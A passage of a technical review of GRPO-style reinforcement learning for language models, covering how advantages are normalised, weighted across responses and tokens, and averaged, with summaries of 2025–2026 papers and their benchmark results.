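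The name can mislead, because the group's squared advantages still sum to 16, with most of that weight now on the single failure. The strength of the whole group's update, $\sigma$, does fall, from 0.5 for an even split to 0.24 for a single failure. With centring alone, the strength is $\sigma^2$, which falls from 0.25 to 0.06. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore slows the fading, although papers often attribute the fading to normalisation as a whole.

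The fading is not obviously harmful either. Zhou and colleagues observe that once the policy has effectively solved a question, further updates mostly raise its confidence and hardly improve its accuracy. They object that GRPO keeps using computation on such questions while it rarely finds a correct response to the hardest ones.

### Equal weight for correct and wrong responses

In any group with both correct and wrong responses, the advantages of the correct responses add up to the same magnitude as those of the wrong ones. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to this balance in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*. It comes from subtracting the group's mean reward, so it remains in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

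Their theoretical argument treats each complete response as one option in a long list. Every option $b$ has a logit $h_b$, a number that the softmax function turns into a probability $\pi_b$. One update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logit by

$$\Delta h_b = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[b \text{ sampled}]\,A_b - C\,\pi_b\big), \qquad C = \sum_i A_i$$

In GRPO, $C$ is zero, so the logit of a response outside the sample does not change. Yu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has no built-in way to explore correct responses it has not yet sampled. If the positive advantages outweighed the negative ones, $C$ would be positive and the update would lower the logits of unsampled responses. If the negative advantages outweighed the positive ones, the update would raise those logits, including those of wrong responses. A real language model does not store a separate logit for every response,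 and changing its parameters for one response also affects many others, so the equation is mainly a guide to the direction of the effect.

One experiment tested the idea by multiplying all positive advantages by 10 in one run and dividing them by 10 in another. It used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with eight responses per question from MATH. The experiment measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows whether the model can find a solution if it gets many attempts.

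For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH from 63.4% to 76.5% but lowered pass@256 from 96.3% to 95.0%. On AMC23, a set of 40 American competition problems, pass@256 fell from 100% to 92.5%. Multiplying the positive advantages by 10 brought no improvement, and with more than 16 attempts it did much worse than the other versions on MATH and the 2025 AIME. Entropy, which measures the variety of the model's responses, also fell fastest in this run. Dividing the positive advantages by 10 gave better pass@k than GRPO on all three tests, and the gap widened as $k$ grew. But entropy kept rising in that run, and late in training the number of questions with no correct response suddenly increased. Yu and colleagues suspect that wrong responses that already had high probability under the policy had displaced correct ones.

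These runs changed the total weight as well as the symmetry. Multiplying one half of the weight by 10 makes the total 5.5 times as large, and dividing that half by 10 reduces the total to 55% of the original. The first run therefore took much larger steps than GRPO and the second took smaller ones, and step size can itself affect how varied the responses remain.

These experiments led to A-GRAE, a method that reduces positive advantages while the average reward of the batch is low and restores them as it rises. It also shifts weight from easy questions to hard ones during training. A-GRAE raised pass@1 from GRPO's 76.5% to 78.3% on MATH and from 10.3% to 11.3% on the 2025 AIME. Pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, or three more of the 30 problems. When Yu and colleagues tested the two parts separately, reducing positive advantages mainly helped pass@k, and shifting weight to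 hard questions mainly helped pass@1. W-REINFORCE, an earlier method that also favours learning from wrong responses, matched or slightly beat A-GRAE at pass@256 on all three tests but did worse at pass@1.

### Rare solutions that the group misses

All correct responses in a group get the same advantage, whatever method they use. If five correct responses solve a problem with algebra and one uses geometry, algebra gets five sixths of the positive weight. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how this can create a feedback loop, in which the method that the policy samples more often gets more reinforcement, so the policy samples it even more often. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) similarly warns that groups of near-identical responses give frequent patterns of reasoning too much influence. *ReCo* (2026) counters the effect by dividing a response's weight by the expected number of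 times the policy would produce it in a group.

Here dilution is a real problem, although the standard deviation is not its source. A rare correct method shares the positive side with more common correct methods, and often it does not appear in the group at all. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often that happens. Let the policy answer correctly with probability $\mu$, and let $\tau$ be the part of that probability that belongs to the rare method. In a group of $N$ responses, the chance that the update goes ahead without the rare method is

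$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that no response uses the rare method. The other two remove the cases where all responses are correct by common methods or all are wrong, since GRPO learns nothing from either.

If the policy is right half the time and uses the rare method in 5% of its responses, the chance of an update that misses the method is 45% with two responses, 71% with four, 66% with eight, 44% with 16 and 19% with 32. The risk is highest at intermediate sizes, including the eight responses that many training runs use, because the responses in very small groups are often all correct or all wrong, which produces no update, and large groups usually include the rare method.

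When a group misses the rare method, the update can lower that method's probability even if its logit doesn't change, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. For example, a policy might give 40% probability to a common correct response, 5% to a rare correct response and 30% to one wrong response, with other wrong responses making up the rest. If an update raises the common correct response's logit by 0.1 and lowers the 30% wrong response's logit by 0.1, the total probability of a correct response rises from 45% to about 48.5%, but the rare one falls from 5% to 4.93%. Such losses add up over many updates. In a simulation with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct, Plyusov and colleagues found that middle-sized groups concentrated the policy on the fewest correct responses.

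They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose Alibaba model, with different group sizes and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Responses per question | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
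| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

Pass@1 rises steadily with group size, while pass@256 falls as the group grows to eight responses and then partly recovers. A more direct measure, the trained model's log-probability on correct solutions to which the original model gave low probability, shows the same dip. Training with eight responses reduced it the most, and training with two reduced it the least.

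F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by a *focal weight*, $(1 - k/N)^\gamma$, where $k/N$ is the fraction of responses that are correct. The idea comes from object detection, where focal loss reduces the weight of examples that a model already handles well. Plyusov and colleagues recommend starting with $\gamma = 0.5$. In a group of eight, this multiplies each advantage by 0.94 when one response is correct, 0.71 when four are, and 0.35 when seven are.

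The weight applies equally to every response in a group, so it cannot favour a rare correct one. It helps preserve rare correct responses only indirectly, by reinforcing common solutions less once the policy often succeeds. Plyusov and colleagues tested the weight with GRPO and two related algorithms on three models, always using groups of eight responses. Average pass@256 on mathematics rose in all nine combinations of algorithm and model, by a mean of 3.9 points, and pass@1 never fell.

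Two of the paper's experiments complicate this explanation. In one, a model had to find the shortest path through mazes that each had only one correct answer. The model had no rare correct answer to forget, yet pass@k still dropped during ordinary GRPO training and the focal weight still helped. Part of its benefit must therefore come from moving weight between questions.

The other experiment lowered GRPO's learning rate to match the average reduction in advantages under the focal weight. With eight responses, this alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 69.2%, so smaller steps account for 5.1 points of F-GRPO's 6.2-point improvement. On benchmarks outside mathematics, they account for only 2 of the 7.4 points. Smaller steps may also explain some of the success of Yu and colleagues' better run, which had less total weight than GRPO.

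### Lucky guesses with the largest weight

A lone correct response may also have too much influence. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), Wang, Basu and colleagues point out that the checker evaluates only the final answer, so a response that guesses correctly gets the same advantage as one that works the answer out. They call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing the *spurious advantage*. In a group of 16, a lone correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct response in an even split. PPO-style clipping does not reduce this advantage, because it limits only the change in token probabilities.

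Multiple-choice questions show the problem most clearly. With four options, a policy that only guesses gets about four of 16 responses right. If it gets exactly four right, each of them receives an advantage of 1.73. About 5% of the time it gets only one right, which is worse than chance, and GRPO gives that response the largest possible weight. If the policy can reason its way to the answer 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, fewer than a third of its correct responses come from reasoning.

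Guessing also matters in datasets that look open-ended. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers to about 7,400 MATH training problems by form and found that 56% belonged to small sets of possible answers. Almost a quarter of the answers were whole numbers from −10 to 10. A random guess from that range would be right 4.8% of the time, so with 16 such guesses there is a 37% chance that exactly one is right. The share of problems with small answer sets falls from 69% at the easiest level of MATH to 46% at the hardest.

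Another of their figures overstates the danger. They report that a policy choosing at random from the ten most popular answers would score 20.6%. A random choice from a list cannot do better than the best answer on it, and always answering "2" scores only 2.69%. The 20.6% must be the share of problems whose answer is on the list, so a random choice would be right about 2% of the time.

Their alternative, SIGNBALANCE, gives every correct response the same advantage $c$, however many there are. Wrong responses get

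$$A_{\text{wrong}} = -c\,\frac{n^+}{n^-}$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses, so that the two sides still balance. With one correct response out of 16, the correct one gets $c$ and each wrong one gets $-c/15$. Wang and colleagues describe the size of the new advantage as independent of the group's make-up. If the counts are those of the group, as the paper defines them, this is true only of correct responses. A lone wrong response among 16 would get $-15c$.

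The comparison used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, trained on MATH with 16 responses per question. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 34.2% with GRPO and 36.6% with SIGNBALANCE. As the guessing theory predicts, nearly all of the gain came from the four benchmarks with small answer sets, where average accuracy was 4.5 points higher with SIGNBALANCE. On the four open-answer benchmarks, the average was only 0.2 points higher, and accuracy on one of them, MATH-500, was lower, at 53.6% compared with 56.6% for GRPO.

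Some details weaken the case. The largest gain, from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT-Math, is about four questions, since every score on that test is a multiple of 1/64. DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps the division by the standard deviation, reached the same 71.9% there and beat SIGNBALANCE on two other tests with small answer sets. Wang and colleagues also show solutions in which the GRPO-trained model derived the right answer and then chose the wrong letter, which is a different fault from guessing.

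An ablation, which tested the parts of the method one at a time, suggests that the balance between positive and negative advantages matters as well. Accuracy averaged 35.1% when all responses had an advantage of the same size, positive or negative, and restoring the balance added another 1.5 points. On the larger Qwen2.5-3B-Base, the full method's lead over GRPO shrank to one point, 43.8% against 42.8%, but it no longer lost accuracy on MATH-500. A 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia scored 37.8% with SIGNBALANCE, compared with 36.0% for Search-R1, an established method for training such models. One of the six benchmarks accounted for about 70% of that difference.

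### Opposite corrections to the group's weight

The two diagnoses can both be correct. Plyusov and colleagues worry about correct methods that the group misses or swamps with common ones, and Wang and colleagues about correct answers that involve no method at all. Their corrections, however, pull in opposite directions. SIGNBALANCE is the same as multiplying all of GRPO's advantages in a group by $c\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, a factor that grows with the number of correct responses. F-GRPO's focal weight shrinks with that number. For a group of eight, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the advantages are:

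| Correct responses | Response | GRPO | F-GRPO | SIGNBALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 2.65 | 2.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | wrong | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| 4 | correct | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 4 | wrong | −1.00 | −0.71 | −1.00 |
| 7 | correct | 0.38 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 7 | wrong | −2.65 | −0.94 | −7.00 |

The right correction for a task depends largely on how often a guess succeeds. A lone correct response is probably a real solution if the answer is a long expression that nobody could guess, so reducing its weight discards scarce information. When the answer is one of four letters, a lone success is weak evidence that the reasoning was sound. MATH contains problems of both kinds, so a single rule for the whole dataset will give some lone successes the wrong weight. A trainer could estimate the guessing rate for each problem from the form of its answer, as Wang and colleagues did for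 the dataset, and reduce the weight of lone successes only where that rate is high.

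## How a response's advantage is spread over its tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a 400-token solution goes wrong at token 250, the 249 correct tokens before the mistake get the same negative advantage as the mistake, and so does every filler word. How much useful signal this wastes depends on how the tokens' contributions add up within the response and across the group.

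### The same advantage for a decisive step and a filler word

Tokens with the same advantage get updates of different sizes, depending on how likely the policy thought they were. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. The update multiplies this by the advantage, so a token with a probability of 99% gets 0.01 times the advantage, while one with a probability of 30% gets 0.7 times the advantage. This means the update hardly changes predictable filler, but it reinforces an unusual turn of phrase in a correct proof as much as an equally unusual idea that made the proof work.

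These errors average out over many responses. Suppose the policy can either factor an expression or expand it, and succeeds 60% of the time after factoring and 40% after expanding. When a response that factors fails, the update discourages factoring. But factoring earns a higher average reward, so it becomes more likely over many responses. A word with no effect on success appears in responses that do no better or worse than others on average, so the updates to its probability cancel. The shared advantage is therefore noisy but not systematically wrong, provided that nothing else changes the weights of the tokens.

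The DeepSeek team that introduced GRPO also described a version with finer credit. A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning, and the algorithm pools the step rewards from all responses in the group and standardises them with their common mean and standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the standardised rewards for its own step and all later steps. For two responses with three steps each, the calculation might look like this:

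| Response | Step | Step reward | Standardised reward | Advantage of the step's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | −1.08 |
| A | 2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | −1.81 |
| A | 3 | 0.1 | −2.17 | −2.17 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| B | 2 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The bad third step of response A gets the largest penalty, but the steps before it also get negative advantages. The sum also depends on the number of steps. The first of ten steps that are each slightly better than average gets a larger advantage than the first of three such steps, so a policy might gain by splitting its work into more steps.

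Process rewards did better than outcome rewards on two benchmarks when the DeepSeek team tested them on a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model. But process rewards require a model that can judge individual steps, and reliable training data for such a model is hard to get. The team noted that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully labelled dataset of solution steps, are wrong.

### Division by length and long wrong answers

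GRPO's original formula divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short response and −0.001 in the long one. The weights add up to −1 in both responses, but a mistake in the long one gets only a tenth of the penalty. This dilution comes from averaging over tokens, not over the group.

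The policy gradient contains no such division and gives every token the full advantage as its weight, however long the response is.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing each response's loss by its length favours long wrong answers. Longer wrong responses get a smaller penalty per token, so training discourages them less. Among correct responses, training reinforces the shorter ones more strongly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the division may explain part of this growth. Whether it does so for R1-Zero itself is uncertain, because the formula in the DeepSeek-R1 paper leaves the division out.

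Dividing by response length is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, including those in TRL and verl, and found that all five do it, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where the software packs text into blocks of one fixed length, so dividing by that length only rescales the update.

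Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens a response may have, instead of by the response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

To compare the two algorithms, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tested it on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. At first, responses grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward began to level off, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model showed the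 same difference in length.

The benefit was fewer wasted tokens, with no clear gain in accuracy. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so we can't tell which removal caused the result. Removing the length division is the likelier cause, because it was expected to shorten wrong answers in particular. But the standard-deviation division changes how much easy and hard questions count, and hard questions tend to draw longer answers, so removing it could have affected length too.

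### Averaging over all the tokens in a group

Token-level averaging is another way to remove the division by each response's length. It adds up the contributions of all the tokens in the group and divides once, by the total number of tokens $N$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, s_i, \qquad N = |o_1| + \dots + |o_G|$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of response $i$, the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. DAPO uses this rule, and verl uses it by default. A token has the same weight in a long response as in a short one with the same advantage, so a 1,000-token wrong response has ten times the total weight of a 100-token one.

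Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object that token averaging creates a different bias, because it multiplies the weight of the correct responses and of the wrong responses by the average length of each. If wrong responses are four times as long as correct ones, they get four times the total weight. GRPO's original rule, which they call sequence averaging, keeps the two sides equal but gives each token of a long response less weight.

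Their method, Balanced Aggregation, separates the correct responses from the wrong ones before averaging. It takes the mean over all tokens in the correct responses, does the same for the wrong ones, and then weights each mean by that side's share of the responses in the group. Here is the total weight of each response under the three rules, in a group with two correct and two wrong responses:

| Response | Tokens | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
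|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Correct | 300 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.125 |
| Wrong | 1,200 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.375 |

Balanced Aggregation restores equal totals of 0.5 for the two sides and lets longer responses count for more within each side. In this group, though, a token in a correct response still has four times the weight of a token in a wrong one, because the wrong responses contain four times as many tokens in total. When a side has only one response, that response gets the same weight as under sequence averaging. A lone wrong response therefore still gets a weaker penalty per token the longer it is, the effect Liu and colleagues wanted to remove.

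The two papers also use the word "bias" differently. Liu and colleagues mean a departure from the gradient of the expected reward. A long response counts for more in that gradient because it consists of more choices. Huang and colleagues mean an imbalance between reinforcement and discouragement. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, that imbalance is not a bias within a single group, but dividing by a token total that varies between groups still distorts the relative weights of questions.

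The size of the training loss does not show whether the policy is improving, although Huang and colleagues use it as evidence that token averaging is harmful. They show that the loss stays far above zero with token averaging and close to zero with the other two rules, which follows from the arithmetic of the weights. In the example, the weights under token averaging sum to −0.6, so the loss is 0.6 before the policy has changed. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for the first update step without a KL penalty. With equal token weights, the objective measures whether better responses are longer, and dividing by length makes it exactly zero.

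Benchmark scores are better evidence. Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, for 500 steps with groups of 16, and changed only the averaging rule. This table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in programming. In each cell, the first number is the highest accuracy during training and the second is the accuracy at the end, both in per cent:

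| Training data and model | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8, 34.5 | 36.0, 33.6 | 36.3, 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5, 44.8 | 48.8, 43.6 | 49.3, 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1, 31.7 | 35.4, 32.9 | 34.2, 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1, 46.1 | 48.4, 43.5 | 48.8, 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings, but only one of those leads was larger than 0.3 points (47.0% against 44.8%). It had the highest peak accuracy in two settings. Token averaging lost the most accuracy between its peak and the end of training in every setting.

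Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sequence averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B. This holds in six of the eight comparisons in the table. They attribute the difference to response length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses varied more in length, so giving every response equal weight did more harm. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap in length between its correct and wrong responses, and token averaging distorts the balance between the two groups most when that gap is large.

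### Openings that every response shares

Responses to the same question often begin with the same words, such as "To solve this problem". Until they diverge, their tokens and contexts are identical, so their gradients are too. Fontana and colleagues show that a shared opening's total contribution to the update is its gradient times the sum of the advantages of the responses that contain it, with each advantage multiplied by that response's token weight.

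With equal token weights, an opening that all the responses share has a net weight of zero, because the advantages sum to zero. This is sensible, since an opening common to successes and failures doesn't help predict which will succeed. If only some responses use the opening, its net weight is the sum of their advantages, which measures how well they did relative to the group. In an evenly split group of eight, an opening that appears in three correct responses and one wrong one gets a net weight of +2.

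Dividing by length prevents the cancellation. In the group of four above, the token weights for a shared opening sum to +0.0025 under sequence averaging, the same as if only the 100-token correct response had used it. The update reinforces the opening only because the correct responses were shorter. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the division encourages short outputs even when length is unrelated to quality. Balanced Aggregation has a milder version of the same problem, with a sum of about +0.0019, while token averaging gives exactly zero.

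One update probably has a small effect, because when every response in a group starts with the same token, the policy usually gave that token a high probability already, and high-probability tokens have small gradients. The result is also theoretical, and Fontana and colleagues do not measure how much the effect changes a trained model.

### The cancellation hypothesis

Identical openings are the simplest case of a more general effect. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured the probability of every token before and after single GRPO updates. The probabilities of nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage. The proportions of tokens that became more and less likely were almost the same in correct and wrong responses. When the update used only the correct responses, most of this *token flipping*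 disappeared.

The explanation is that changing the parameters for one token also changes the probabilities of others. To a first approximation, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\, g_j \cdot g_k\Big)$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of that log-probability, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. The first term is the effect of the token's own advantage, and the sum collects the effects of all the other tokens. If enough similar tokens have the opposite advantage, the sum outweighs the first term and the token flips.

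Most pairs of tokens barely affect each other. Using the gradient of the model's last layer as a stand-in for the full gradient, Cheng and colleagues find that the product $g_j \cdot g_k$ is large mainly when both tokens are the same word in similar contexts and the policy gave each a probability well below 1. If those probabilities are $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$, the product contains a factor of roughly $(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k)$, which is 0.49 when both are 30% and 0.0001 when both are 99%.

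They tested this by leaving selected tokens out of an update and measuring how another token's probability changed. Randomly chosen tokens had raised that probability about 50% of the time, as expected by chance, while uncertain occurrences of the same word had raised it 75% of the time.

The *cancellation hypothesis*, which builds on this, is that summing the updates over a group can turn one advantage per response into rough credit for individual tokens. If a token appears equally often in correct and wrong responses, its updates largely cancel, while a token more common in correct responses becomes more likely overall. Chang and colleagues use the same algebra to argue that extra responses add less and less to the update. They treat the cancelled part as a loss, but under the cancellation hypothesis much of it was not worth keeping.

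Two measurements support the idea. After an update on correct responses alone, most of the increase in probability went to symbols, articles and other formatting tokens, but with the full GRPO update the increase shifted towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions. Parts of speech are a crude guide to reasoning, and the second measurement is more direct. Cheng and colleagues sampled many continuations of a response with and without a given token and compared how often each set reached the correct answer. On average, tokens that GRPO had made more likely helped more than tokens it had made less likely, in both correct and wrong responses. The difference grew when the batch contained more questions or more responses per question.

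If cancellation is useful, responses to one question should be in the same update. Many training systems instead split each batch at random into smaller ones and update the policy after each, so a correct response and its wrong counterparts can end up in different steps. Cheng and colleagues tested two remedies with eight responses per question. One kept all the responses to a question together, and the other postponed an update until it contained enough correct and enough wrong responses. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, was:

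| Model | Random split | Questions kept together | Balanced rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The 7.2-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is partly due to the collapse of training with the random split. The gain for the 4-billion-parameter model was 1.7 points. Deliberately preventing cancellation by putting correct and wrong responses into separate updates made performance much worse. These results fit the hypothesis but don't isolate the effect of cancellation, because balancing the rewards also discards some responses and changes which questions the policy learns from, and a complete group gives a less noisy update for other reasons.

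The experiments used token averaging, under which opposing updates to a shared token's probability can cancel fully. GRPO divides by response length, which gives a token in a short correct response more weight than the same token in a long wrong one, so the updates would cancel less completely.

### When one reward per response costs too much

Cancellation needs many responses to compare. A critic can distinguish good from bad parts of a single response, which is more useful when responses are long and take a lot of compute to generate. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to find out when adding a critic is worthwhile.

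They judge each method by how closely its update points along the true policy gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine of the angle between the two is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical. The *alignment* $c$ is the cosine the method would reach with unlimited data, and the *noise scale* $\nu$ measures how much its estimates vary from batch to batch. A critic usually lowers the noise, but its errors can lower the alignment, which a larger batch cannot correct. GRPO has better alignment and more noise, so it gains more from large batches.

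Spreading one reward over more actions increases the noise. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per attempt to 4,032 with 200. With perfect alignment, a batch of 1,024 attempts would give a cosine of 0.94 at 5 actions and 0.45 at 200.

The language-model runs followed the same pattern. With a 3-billion-parameter model on short mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 responses. With 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. In the longer task, a 4-billion-parameter model worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO led by up to 5.9 points on this task with batches of 128 and 512, and GRPO caught up only at 2,048.

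The critic also saved computation when there were few responses per update. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the GPU-hours (91 against 342). With 2,048 responses, however, GRPO matched PPO's accuracy with 18% to 29% less computation.

Wei and colleagues trained these critics before the main run and showed them reference solutions or the tests that would grade the task, which a trainer may not be able to do. Each method also had only one training run per batch size on the terminal tasks. PPO's lead may not come entirely from finer credit, because in the robot tasks, a version that used the critic only as a baseline and kept the actual final reward did almost exactly as well as the version that relied lightly on the critic's predictions.

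Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, go further and replace the final reward with the critic's estimate. Their method, AC2, takes the beginning of an earlier response and samples 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic estimates how likely each unfinished attempt is to succeed, and the advantage is that estimate minus the group's mean. AC2 keeps GRPO's centring but applies it to a section of a response, and the policy doesn't have to finish every attempt.

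Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, was trained to write olympiad proofs of up to 50,000 tokens. GRPO's best score on a benchmark of 60 problems was 18.5%. AC2 passed that score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text and eventually reached 20.6%. A version of GRPO that also started from the beginnings of earlier responses, but ran every response to the end, needed far more computation than AC2 for the same results, so reusing those beginnings doesn't explain the gain.

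Assigning credit still more finely, to sections of 2,000 tokens, gave worse results, with the score peaking at 16.6% and then falling to 13.6%. Wen and colleagues suggest that a critic judges longer stretches of reasoning more accurately. AC2 also stalled when it started using the critic on every problem as soon as the critic's average error was low. It worked when it started using the critic on each problem only after the critic had been accurate on that problem's finished responses. This requires several passes over the training problems, so the method does not yet suit runs that use each problem only once.

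## How dividing by the standard deviation reweights easy and hard prompts

The policy's update is an average over the groups in a training batch, which cover many questions. For any single group, centring and standardisation update the policy in the same direction, but standardisation also divides the size of that update by the group's standard deviation. Because the standard deviation varies between groups, the two methods weight easy, medium and hard questions differently.

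### Evenly split groups give the largest updates

When rewards are 0 or 1, a group's update is $\sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the mean scores of its correct and wrong responses. Bay and Yearick call this the *group-standard-deviation identity*. If the rewards are centred but not divided by $\sigma$, the difference in mean scores is instead multiplied by the variance, $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of correct responses.

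Both factors are largest when half the responses are correct, but the variance falls away faster on either side:

| Fraction correct | Factor with centring | Compared with an even split | Factor with standardisation | Compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 100% | 0.500 | 100% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.188 | 75% | 0.433 | 87% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.090 | 36% | 0.300 | 60% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 19% | 0.218 | 44% |
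| 1% or 99% | 0.010 | 4% | 0.099 | 20% |

Dividing by the standard deviation therefore reduces the extra weight that medium-difficulty questions get under centring alone, but it doesn't make very easy or very hard questions count for more than medium ones.

### The objective that GRPO climbs

The factor is only part of the update, because the difference between the mean scores also depends on the solve rate $p$. In a very large group, the averages settle at their expected values, $m_+$ for correct responses and $m_-$ for wrong ones. The policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 gives $\nabla p = p\,m_+$. The average score over all responses is zero, so $p\,m_+ + (1-p)\,m_- = 0$. Together these give

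$$m_+ - m_- = \frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

Multiplying by the variance, $p(1-p)$, leaves exactly $\nabla p$. Centring alone therefore climbs the solve rate itself. Multiplying by the standard deviation instead gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

so GRPO climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, averaged over the questions. This reading comes from Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reached it independently.

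GRPO weights a small gain in a prompt's solve rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.05$ or $0.95$. Raising the solve rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.020 to the objective, while raising it from 5% to 6% adds 0.044. With centring alone, either gain adds 0.01.

An even split gets the largest update despite having the smallest weight, because the solve rate responds least to training near 0% and 100%. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets the solve rate through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of $p$ is then $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a solve rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 5%. GRPO multiplies the first slope by 2 and the second by 4.6, which gives updates of 0.50 and 0.22, so the larger weight at 5% only partly offsets the smaller slope.

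Statisticians have long used the same arcsine function to make the variance of a proportion nearly independent of its expected value. The fraction correct in $G$ attempts has a variance of $p(1-p)/G$, which depends on the solve rate $p$, but twice the arcsine of the square root of that fraction has a variance of about $1/G$ at almost any solve rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out this connection but leave open whether it makes training more stable.

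The derivation assumes one update per batch of responses, so that clipping has no effect, and it ignores the KL penalty. It also requires rewards of 0 and 1. For other rewards, no function of the average reward plays this role, according to *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

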